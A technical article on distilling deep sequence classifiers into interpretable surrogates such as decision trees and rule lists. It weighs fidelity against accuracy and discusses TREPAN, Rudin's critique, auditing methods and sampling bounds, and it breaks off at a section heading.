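# Distilling a Deep Sequence Classifier into an Interpretable Surrogate: Accuracy, Fidelity and Trust

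## Sequence classifiers, surrogates, and the difference between accuracy and fidelity

A sequence classifier is a program that takes an ordered series of items and returns one label from a fixed list. The items may be the words of a product review, the readings of a heart monitor or the bases in a stretch of DNA. Their order matters because "not cheap but good" and "not good but cheap" contain the same four words but should get different labels. The most accurate sequence classifiers are usually deep neural networks. They learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell the reasons for a decision by reading those weights.

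One remedy is to train a much simpler model to give the same labels as the network, and to read that model instead. The network is called the teacher and the simple model its surrogate. Researchers have worked on this for more than thirty years under several names (rule extraction, model extraction, distillation). These names don't make clear that the work differs in purpose, which matters when judging the result.

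### From a sequence to a label

A recurrent network takes the items one at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers computed from the sequence so far, and at each step combines it with the new item to produce the next hidden state. After the last item, an output layer converts the final hidden state into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

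A transformer processes all the items at once. It starts with one vector per item, which also encodes the item's position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for "good" can reflect a preceding "not". The network then combines the final vectors into one, for instance by averaging them, and converts it into logits and probabilities as a recurrent network does.

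*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons why trained networks are hard to understand. First, they have too many parameters. Second, the effect of one input feature depends on the values of others, so no weight means much in isolation. Third, a concept that a person would recognise is often spread over many hidden units, and each unit contributes to many concepts. Craven was writing about networks with hundreds or thousands of weights, whereas a modern transformer has millions or billions.

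Four kinds of transparent model commonly serve as surrogates. A decision tree applies one test after another and gives the label at the leaf where the input ends up. *ReasonX* (2026) formally describes each path from the root to a leaf as a conjunction of conditions, which amounts to a rule. A rule list is an ordered list of if–then statements, and the first one that applies determines the label. A linear scorecard gives each feature a small whole number of points, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, moves between them with each symbol of the sequence, and accepts or rejects depending on the state it ends in. Only the automaton works on the sequence directly. For the other three, someone must first turn the sequence into features, such as "contains the word *refund*" or "mean of the last ten readings", and the choice of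 features limits what the surrogate can express.

A model's transparency also depends on its size. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but general agreement that trees, rules and scores are comprehensible when they have few parameters. Each split in a tree with ten thousand leaves can be read, but the whole tree is too large to understand. Builders therefore set a complexity budget, a limit on depth or on the number of rules, variables or states.

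### The basic recipe

Building a surrogate takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the teacher will meet.
2. Run the teacher on each input and record its label.
3. Fit the transparent model to those labels, within the complexity budget.
4. Test the result on fresh inputs and count how often the two models agree.

This recipe uses neither the gold labels, which are the labels the dataset records as correct, nor the teacher's weights. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) call their version black-box because it needs only the teacher's output for a given input and so works with any type of model. Gold labels cost money, but the teacher can label new inputs for almost nothing, so a builder who can generate plausible inputs can have as much training data as the surrogate needs.

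Vidal and Ferry write the task as an optimisation, and it helps to spell out their general form for classification. Let $f$ be the teacher, $g$ the surrogate, $\mathcal{G}$ the family of permitted surrogates (all trees, say) and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the collected inputs:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq f(x_i)] \; + \; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)$$

The bracket equals 1 for each input on which the models disagree and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the rate of disagreement. $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If size means number of leaves and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf lowers the objective only when it removes disagreement on more than 1% of the inputs. Many builders replace the penalty with a hard cap on size, which has much the same effect.

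Most tree-growing programs solve this problem only approximately. They choose the best available split at each step and never revise it, so they can miss the best tree of a given size. Exact solvers exist for small trees and rule lists, and Vidal and Ferry point out that a builder can reuse them by replacing the gold labels with the teacher's outputs. Even a perfect solution guarantees agreement only on the $n$ inputs in the sum. Stricter methods require $g(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input. This is feasible for some teachers made of decision trees, though even checking whether one tree is equivalent to a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. For deep sequence networks, builders normally settle for agreement on a sample.

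### Hard and soft labels

In the recipe above, the teacher supplies hard labels, one class per input, which discards its class probabilities. Two reviews may both be labelled "positive" in the surrogate's training data even though the teacher gave one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.51. A soft label keeps the teacher's probabilities for all classes.

When the teacher is very confident, however, its soft labels look almost like hard ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns probability $10^{-6}$ of being a 3 and $10^{-9}$ of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. Those ratios show which 2s resemble which other digits, but the numbers are too close to zero to influence training. Their remedy is to divide the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying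 softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary softmax, and higher values flatten the distribution. For example, three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20 at $T = 4$. The ranking stays the same, but the order of the two less likely classes now has some influence on training. The student, the model that learns from the teacher, trains against the softened probabilities at the same temperature and uses $T = 1$ after training.

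On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single number, its bias against that class. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits.

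"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that the best temperature depends on the student's size, which matters for surrogates because they are much smaller than their teachers. With 300 or more units per layer, any temperature above 8 gave similar results, but with only 30, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits one by one, including the strongly negative ones, which may be mostly noise. A student with little capacity probably does better if it ignores those negative logits.

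Hinton and colleagues also recommend mixing in the gold labels with a low weight, because a student that cannot match the teacher exactly should err towards the correct answer. This is good advice for training an accurate student but doubtful for inspecting the teacher, since it pulls the surrogate away from the teacher's wrong decisions, which are the ones an auditor most wants to see.

Soft labels suit some surrogates better than others. A tree can store the average of the teacher's probabilities at each leaf, and a scorecard can fit them by regression. An automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot represent them. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) is one attempt to extend distillation from neural students to transparent ones.

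### From rule extraction to distillation

The earliest methods searched for if–then rules by testing candidates against a network one at a time, as Saito and Nakano did in 1988 in work that Craven reviews. With $n$ yes/no features there are $3^n$ candidates, because each feature can appear as true, appear as false, or be absent. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion. Researchers limited the length of the rules to keep the search manageable, so they missed any longer ones.

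*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. Its algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree from examples labelled by the network, and queries the network for more when a branch has too few. It was tested on four tasks, two of which involved DNA sequences. On recognising protein-coding regions, a tree learned directly from the gold labels had 155 internal nodes and 90.3% accuracy, while TREPAN's had 10 internal nodes and 91.4% accuracy. Counting nodes slightly overstates the difference in size, because each TREPAN node can test several features, but counting every feature mentioned still gives 36 for TREPAN against 155.

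Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) took the next step for a different reason. They wanted to run large ensembles of models on devices with little memory or computing power, such as hearing aids, so they trained small models to imitate the ensembles and called this model compression. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues added the temperature and called the method distillation. In one speech recognition test, a single distilled network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten networks. But their students were also neural networks, smaller than the teachers and no easier to interpret. Two years later, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* returned to decision trees and to the original aim of understanding the teacher.

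Both compression and explanation involve training a student model to imitate a teacher. In compression, imitation is a means of making the student accurate, while in explanation it is the goal.

### Two measures and two trade-offs

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the gold label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the teacher's label. Craven and Shavlik already defined both this way and measured them on test examples they had not used to build the tree. Bastani and colleagues state that a closer approximation is therefore a better interpretation, even if the teacher performs poorly. One of their teachers, a neural network that classified wines by origin, scored only 0.795 against the gold labels on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The extracted tree scored 0.755 against the gold labels and 0.913 against the network, so it is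 a fairly good description of the network even though both are mediocre wine classifiers.

Papers measure fidelity differently, so it helps to check which measure a paper reports. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses F1 against the teacher's labels. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as a loss, so lower is better, and describes this as somewhat paradoxical. When the teacher outputs a number, as the automatic essay marker does in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), the usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's scores that the surrogate reproduces. None of these measures converts into a percentage of matching labels.

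One of the trade-offs in surrogate modelling is between size and fidelity. A larger surrogate can usually follow the teacher more closely, but it is harder to read. *J-Miner* (2026), which extracts compact rules from language models trained for classification, shows the usual pattern of diminishing gains. Across six two-class tasks, rules that used a single internal variable of the network matched 76.7% of its decisions on average, and rules that used sixteen matched 88.8%. Always giving the network's most frequent label would have matched between 50.0% and 57.2%, depending on the task. Most of the improvement over that baseline therefore came from the first variable, and the next fifteen together added about twelve points. Sometimes extra size adds almost nothing. When Craven applied TREPAN to a network that forecast the dollar–mark exchange rate, the first node of the tree brought fidelity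 to nearly 80%, and further nodes hardly changed it.

Fidelity and accuracy have no fixed trade-off, because a surrogate that departs from its teacher may be correcting the teacher's mistakes or adding its own. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found student image classifiers that had the capacity to match their teachers, failed to do so, and generalised better as a result. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and accuracy in language models. In the regression tasks of *Faithful to What?* (2025), by contrast, linear surrogates tracked a network closely but still predicted worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

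### How far fidelity constrains accuracy

For classification, simple counting shows how far the two measures can drift apart. Take a task with two classes, and let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $F$ the fidelity and $s$ the surrogate's accuracy, all on the same inputs. Where the models agree, they are right together or wrong together. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, since there are only two labels. Let $v$ be the share of all inputs on which they disagree and the surrogate is right. The teacher is right on the remaining disagreements, a share of $1 - F - v$. The surrogate's accuracy is the teacher's, less what the surrogate loses and plus what it gains:

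$$s = a - (1 - F - v) + v = a + F - 1 + 2v$$

Only $v$ is unknown. It cannot be negative, so $s$ is at least $a + F - 1$. It cannot exceed the total disagreement, $1 - F$, or the teacher's error rate, $1 - a$, because the surrogate can gain only where the teacher is wrong. Putting in the smaller of these two limits gives $1 + a - F$ when $F \geq a$ and $1 + F - a$ when $F < a$, and therefore

$$a + F - 1 \;\leq\; s \;\leq\; 1 - |a - F|$$

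Suppose the teacher is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on 900, so that $a = 0.95$ and $F = 0.90$. In the worst case, the teacher is right on all 100 inputs where they disagree, and the surrogate gets 850 right. In the best case, the surrogate corrects all 50 of the teacher's errors but makes 50 new ones, and gets 950 right. Its accuracy therefore lies between 0.85 and 0.95. It cannot be more accurate than this teacher, because the formula requires $F > 2a - 1$ for that, and here $F$ only equals $2a - 1$. Both limits also hold with more than two classes, where a surrogate that disagrees with a wrong teacher may also be wrong.

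TREPAN's published results on four two-class tasks show where real surrogates fall within the range. The last column gives $v$, calculated by rearranging the formula for $s$.

| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Possible tree accuracy | Actual tree accuracy | Disagreements where the tree was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 78.6–90.4% | 81.8% | 27% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 85.7% | 76.3–95.1% | 87.6% | 40% |
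| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 86.5–98.3% | 91.4% | 32% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 95.9% | 88.1–96.3% | 90.8% | 33% |

When the tree and the network disagreed, the network was right more often, but the tree was right in a quarter to two fifths of the cases, so not every disagreement was an error by the surrogate.

The same inequality also limits fidelity when the two accuracies are known, since $a$, $s$ and $F$ are each the rate of agreement between two of three sets of labels: the teacher's, the surrogate's and the gold ones. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, but weaker models can agree on far fewer. Craven's exchange-rate network was right on 61.6% of days and the extracted tree on 60.6%. These accuracies alone would allow any fidelity from 22% to 99%. The measured fidelity was close to 80%, so the two models gave opposite predictions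 on about one day in five despite their similar accuracy.

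## Deciding whether to distil at all

Suppose a hospital has a network that labels heart-monitor recordings as normal or abnormal. The hospital might want a surrogate to replace the network with something staff can check by hand, to explain the network's decisions to doctors, to audit the network for faults, or to learn which patterns in a recording go with heart trouble. The purpose determines whether accuracy or fidelity matters.

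| Purpose | Measure that matters | Role of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the network | Accuracy | Supplies training labels, then retires |
| Explain its decisions | Fidelity | Stays in use |
| Audit it | Fidelity, plus a comparison with the gold labels | Stays in use or awaits approval |
| Learn about the data | Accuracy | A tool that may or may not help |

If a surrogate will replace the network, it has to be accurate about patients, and it hardly matters whether it agrees with the network. A surrogate used to explain the network has to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes. A researcher who wants to learn about hearts needs accuracy about patients, because a faithful copy of a mistaken network won't help. An auditor needs information about both the network and the patients, to find out what the network does and then judge whether it should do that.

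### Copying the teacher means copying its mistakes

Zhou (2004) showed in *Rule Extraction* that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. At the time, researchers judged extracted rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify inputs the same way) and comprehensibility (the number and length of the rules). Zhou and colleagues had built an algorithm with two settings, one with high fidelity and moderate accuracy and the other with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The four criteria gave no basis for choosing between them.

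Zhou's argument can be made with a single test input that the network gets wrong. Suppose the builder can change the surrogate's rules for that input alone. Copying the network's label gives higher fidelity but lower accuracy than giving the gold label. A surrogate with 100% fidelity has the same accuracy as the network, so one that started out more accurate must lose accuracy to reach 100% fidelity.

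Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two tasks. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is a means to an accurate and readable model, so fidelity should not count. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the network, so accuracy should not count, and rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable because they don't show how it works.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs that the teacher gets wrong, because on all others a closer copy is also more accurate. On all four TREPAN tasks, the network was right in most of the cases where it and the tree disagreed, so a perfect copy would have been more accurate than the actual tree. The conflict becomes serious when the surrogate is already about as accurate as its teacher. A builder should still choose between fidelity and accuracy before training, because the choice determines whether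 to train on the teacher's labels or the gold labels.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects surrogates as a way to justify decisions that seriously affect people. If a surrogate agrees with a loan-approval network on 90% of applications, it is wrong about the network's decision on one in ten. A refused applicant who is given the surrogate's rule as the reason therefore cannot rely on it, and without a reliable explanation has no grounds for trusting the network either.

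Someone with access to both models can compare their labels for this applicant, but that doesn't show whether the surrogate's explanation is right. If the labels differ, the applicant has no explanation, and if they match, the network may still have reached its label for different reasons. Higher fidelity makes differing labels rarer, and at 100% the surrogate could make every decision itself, so the lender would no longer need the network. The surrogate is therefore either unreliable for individual cases or a reason to discard the network. While both are in use, anyone looking for the cause of a bad decision has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

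Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version of the first half of this argument. Rao measures a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model on every input (its Kolmogorov complexity). If a surrogate is less complex than the network, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the surrogate's shortest program would also compute the network's function, and the network would be no more complex than the surrogate.

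The theorem is weaker than it may sound. It concerns the complexity of the function the network computes, and a network with a million weights may have learned only to detect the word "refund". A single rule can copy that function exactly. The theorem also guarantees only that the surrogate and the network disagree on at least one input, which may never occur in practice. Rao distinguishes the worst-case error over all inputs from the average error over a distribution of inputs, and fidelity is an average-case measure. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in a limited region. This is a reason to state a surrogate's coverage, the part of the input space for which it is meant to hold.

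### Replies to the objection

One reason to distil anyway is that the network is often already in use, and the people with questions about it can't replace it. Rudin proposes two rules that would put pressure on the seller instead. The first would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent one performs equally well. The second, which is weaker, would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate transparent ones are. Either rule might prevent bad deployments, but a patient or regulator dealing with an existing network still needs a way to examine it.

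An audit is also about one particular network, so auditing a better model of the same task is no substitute. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for when the auditor cannot query the model and has only a dataset of its risk scores, the true outcomes and some of the input features. The auditor fits two transparent models of the same kind, one to the scores and one to the outcomes. Both are additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, so the auditor can subtract one from the other to see where the scores depart from the outcomes.

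This method was first tested on scoring models whose workings were partly known. One was a formula that predicts weapon possession in New York police stops by giving 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The surrogate recovered these weights and gave zero to every other feature. Another was the Chicago police's risk score. The police had published 16 features and said that the score used only eight. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, although a model fitted to the actual outcomes did use them.

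Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Prior offences had similar effects in both models, but the model fitted to the scores assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the model fitted to recorded outcomes. The method identifies differences to investigate but does not establish their causes. The outcomes may reflect discrimination, and a statistical test suggested that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses. The successful checks were on fairly simple scores, so they are weak evidence that the method would work as well on a deep sequence network.

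A third reply is that an approximate summary is useful if its error is known. Rudin partly concedes this by suggesting that people call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Anyone with access to the network can test each rule in a surrogate by running the network on fresh inputs that meet the rule's conditions and counting how often its output matches the rule's prediction. If a surrogate with 90% fidelity overall contains one rule that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers and another that holds for 60%, an auditor can use the first and discard the second.

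Rudin's objection therefore succeeds against using surrogates to justify individual decisions. It is much weaker against using them to describe how a network treats groups of inputs, or to find behaviour that someone then checks on the network itself.

### Fit the same model to the gold labels

Jackson Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* tests whether a surrogate that matches a network closely also captures what makes the network accurate. It uses networks that predict a number, and linear surrogates fitted to their outputs. Fidelity is the "linearity score", the $R^2$ of the best linear surrogate $g(x)$ against the network's output $f(x)$:

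$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

For comparison, Eshbaugh also fitted a linear model directly to the data. The last three columns give each model's $R^2$ against the true values.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Surrogate | Direct linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve, $y = x \sin x$ plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
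| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The synthetic curve is a sanity check, since no straight line can fit it. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's output, but it predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network.

It is unsurprising that the direct model did better, because least squares picks the linear model with the smallest squared error on the training data, and no linear surrogate can beat it there. Only the size of the gap is informative, and 0.11 is suspiciously large. If all the models were fitted and scored on the same data, the gap would equal the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove, and that correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98. Some of the gap probably comes from the particular sample or from how the models were fitted.

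The third dataset, on Californian house prices, shows that accuracy can change even when fidelity is stable. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the top and bottom tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth. In the middle range, the typical error was 0.72 for the surrogate and 0.52 for the network. In the top tenth, it was 0.84 for the surrogate and 0.93 for the network, so the surrogate was more accurate there. In the bottom tenth, the linearity score fell to 0.29.

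A model trained directly on the gold labels doesn't always outperform a distilled surrogate. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's tree did better than the one grown from the gold labels. A teacher supplies extra training data and may also smooth over errors in the gold labels. Since either model can do better, a builder should always fit both and compare them on the same held-out test set. The directly trained model should belong to the same family as the surrogate and have the same features and complexity budget.

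If the direct model nearly matches the network's accuracy, a new system has little need for the network. If the surrogate is more accurate than the direct model, distillation has helped, and the surrogate is the better replacement for the network. If the surrogate is less accurate than the direct model, it is useful only for describing the network.

It also helps to measure how often the direct model agrees with the network. If the surrogate has 90% fidelity and the direct model, which never saw the network's labels, has 88%, distillation has added only two points. Most of the surrogate's agreement with the network exists because both learned the same easy cases.

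### A transparent model from the start

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The best-known example compares COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, with a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates on those data are similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading a model, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

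This evidence applies less well to sequences. Age and number of prior offences are meaningful features before anyone trains a model, whereas a deep network's advantage on text or heart recordings comes largely from finding its own features. Vidal and Ferry note that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, even when a solver finds the best possible tree. The direct model from the previous test shows how much accuracy a transparent model would lose on the task. A builder who still controls the network's training can also train it so that a small tree can approximate it.

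### Hybrids that send only some inputs to the network

A transparent model may be good enough for the easy inputs. A hybrid model uses it for those and passes the rest to the network:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the region of inputs that the transparent model $g$ classifies. In this literature, *transparency* means the percentage of inputs that $g$ classifies, as defined in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018). A fully transparent model scores 100% and an ordinary network scores 0%.

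In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) describe a hybrid model that predicts whether someone has a job. Its first rule predicts employment for middle-aged people with no cognitive difficulty, its second predicts no employment for older people, and an opaque model decides the remaining cases. The rules handle 64.3% of the test cases, and the hybrid as a whole is 72.8% accurate. On two of three datasets, the best hybrids handled about 70% of cases with rules and were as accurate as the opaque model alone. All three datasets were tables of personal attributes, and the opaque models were ensembles of trees. A hybrid for sequences would also need a readable test for which sequences are easy enough for its interpretable part.

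A builder can train the rules and the opaque model in either order. Fitting the rules around a finished network leaves the network unchanged. Fitting the rules first lets the builder train the opaque model with extra weight on the inputs it will receive. In experiments by Ferry and colleagues, this weighting raised the opaque model's accuracy on those inputs by up to 2.27 percentage points.

Inside $\Omega$, the rules produce the decision, so Rudin's objection doesn't apply there. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes this as explaining a region with 100% fidelity, and suggests using a separate explanation method for the rest. But the remaining cases are likely to be the hard ones, where people most want an explanation. A hybrid also changes the system's decisions wherever the rules and the network disagree, so it can partly replace a network but can't be used to audit it.

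### Exact compilation

The last alternative is to convert the teacher into a transparent model that gives the same label as the teacher for every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) does this for ensembles of decision trees, which classify an input by a weighted vote.

The method works because every test in such an ensemble compares one feature with one threshold. Together, the thresholds cut the space of inputs into a finite number of boxes. Two inputs in the same box pass and fail exactly the same tests, so they receive the same label. The algorithm then looks for the shallowest single tree that separates boxes with different labels. A region $R$ whose boxes all share a label needs no further test and has depth 0. For any other region, the smallest possible depth is

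$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits of } R} \Big( 1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\} \Big)$$

The algorithm stores the answer for each region and reuses it, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of features, and so does the running time. Ten features with nine thresholds each give $10^{10}$ regions. A faster version handled a dataset with 50 features in under a minute, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest tree.

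Exactness can also make the result unreadable. On six datasets, forests of ten small trees had 51 leaves in total on average, while the shallowest equivalent single trees had 567. For a breast cancer dataset, the figure was 2,279. Many branches handled inputs that cannot occur, such as pregnant men. When Vidal and colleagues removed every branch that no training example reached, the single trees shrank to 33 leaves on average and accuracy barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

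Deep sequence models lack the structure that makes this possible. Their decisions depend on weighted combinations of many inputs instead of separate thresholds, and their inputs vary in length. A finite automaton is a more natural target than a tree, and for recurrent networks an exact one always exists. A computer stores each of the $D$ numbers in the hidden state with a fixed number of bits, $k$, so the network has at most $2^{kD}$ hidden states. Each can become a state of the automaton. But with 100 numbers of 16 bits each, the automaton could have up to $2^{1600}$ states, a number with 482 digits. Many of those states may be unreachable or redundant, which is why extracting a small automaton sometimes works.

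Transformers can be worse. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified transformer in which each position attends to only one other. They proved that an equivalent automaton always exists, but that for some transformers even the smallest one is doubly exponentially larger, meaning that its size grows like $2^{2^n}$. At $n = 10$, that number has 309 digits. This is the worst case, and a transformer trained on a simple pattern may match a small automaton, but proving that it does can still be hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, even deciding whether a transformer accepts any sequence at all takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is equivalent to checking whether the transformer matches a one-state automaton that rejects everything.

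## Distilling a time-series classifier into a decision tree

Most deep sequence networks cannot be compiled exactly into a tree, so the builder usually has to accept an approximate one. The basic method needs two more steps for a time series, which is a sequence of numerical readings such as a heartbeat or the sound of an engine. The builder turns each series into a short list of readable features before growing the tree, and prunes the branches that add little before testing it. The teacher still labels the original series, but the tree receives only the features.

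### Why raw readings make poor features

The simplest features for the tree are the readings themselves. ECG200, a public dataset of 200 heartbeats, has 96 readings per series, so a tree could test whether reading 40 is above 0.8. That test is useful only if the same event falls at the same reading in every series. If a peak comes at reading 40 in one heartbeat and at reading 43 in another, the tree needs a separate branch for each position. A convolutional network slides the same small pattern detectors along the whole series, so it can detect the peak in either position.

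Neighbouring readings are also nearly equal, so several splits are about equally good, and the choice between them depends on chance variation in the training sample. And a rule about readings 40 and 57 means little to a cardiologist, who thinks in terms of shapes.

A builder can instead cut the series into fixed windows and use the mean of each as a feature. This tolerates small shifts, but Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio warn in *LOMATCE* that fixed windows can miss critical subsequences. For example, a peak that straddles two windows may barely change either mean. Features that describe events, such as a steep rise near the start, also tolerate small shifts but avoid this problem.

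### Why deep branches run out of data

Every split divides the training examples between two branches. A balanced tree of depth 5 grown from 1,000 series has about 31 series in each leaf, and uneven splits leave some branches with far fewer. An ordinary tree-growing program therefore chooses its lowest splits from very few examples. In distillation, the builder can add new inputs and use the teacher to label them.

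Craven and Shavlik set TREPAN to consider at least 1,000 inputs before it chooses any split. If too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates the rest. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path from the root to the node.

TREPAN also differs from ordinary programs in the order in which it grows the tree. It always expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

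$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the teacher on those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with fidelity 0.9, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with fidelity 0.5, scores 0.05 and comes first. This order matters under a tight complexity budget, which was 15 internal nodes in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, because it spends the budget where the most disagreement remains. A branch stops early if TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs there share a label.

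Each test can combine several conditions in an "m-of-n" expression, which is true when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions hold. For a heartbeat, a test might require at least two of a steep early rise, a late trough and a high peak. An ordinary tree needs several nodes to express this.

Bastani and colleagues sample from a richer model of the inputs, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data, which represents the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. At each node, the tests on the path confine every feature to an interval. The algorithm reweights the clouds by how much of each lies inside those intervals, picks one at random using these weights, and draws each feature from the permitted part of its bell curve. As the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. More samples therefore remove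 sampling error, but not the errors caused by greedy splitting or the size limit.

Bastani and colleagues compared these trees with ordinary ones fitted to the teacher's labels on the training set, allowing 31 nodes in each. Sampling helped in all five comparisons, though not always by much. For a random forest that classified wines, F1 against the teacher rose from 0.890 to 0.938, but for the neural network on the same task it rose by less than 0.01. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, sampling raised the tree's agreement with the controller from 83.8% to 86.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, sampling raised the reward from 35.6 to 190.0, against 200.0 for the original controller. The additional agreement evidently included decisions that are important for keeping the pole up. A user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* found the sampled trees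 at least as interpretable as the alternatives.

Neither sampler suits raw time series. TREPAN draws each feature independently, so with readings as features it would produce jagged traces that a heart could not produce. The Gaussian mixture has the same problem within each component. The teacher would still label these traces, and the tree would use its splits to imitate the teacher on inputs that never occur in practice.

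Event features add another difficulty, because the teacher needs a series as input and cannot label a list of features. The builder has to generate whole series, extract their features and keep the ones that reach the node in question. Collecting 1,000 inputs for a node that 5% of series reach takes about 20,000 series, which is practical if the builder has a generator of realistic series. *An explanation that lasts*, in ERCIM News, describes LASTS, which uses a variational autoencoder as its generator. This network compresses a series into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. LASTS varies those numbers around one series, rebuilds the results, labels them with the black box and fits a tree to their subsequences. It explains one decision at a time, but the same kind of generator could supply series for a tree that covers all the teacher's decisions.

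A classical bound gives an idea of how many labelled inputs are enough. Suppose the builder chooses from a finite set $H$ of possible trees. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true disagreement with the teacher exceeds the disagreement on the training inputs by at most $\varepsilon$, for every tree in the set, if the number of inputs is at least

$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

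A tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves. With 20 yes/no features and two classes, there are at most $20^7 \times 2^8$ such trees, and setting $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ gives a sample size of about 5,900 inputs. That is a small number of queries to run but a large number of heartbeats to record. The bound is conservative, and smaller samples often work. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) derives a bound for the same case, where the extracted tree does not fit its training examples perfectly.

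### Counting rises, falls, peaks and troughs

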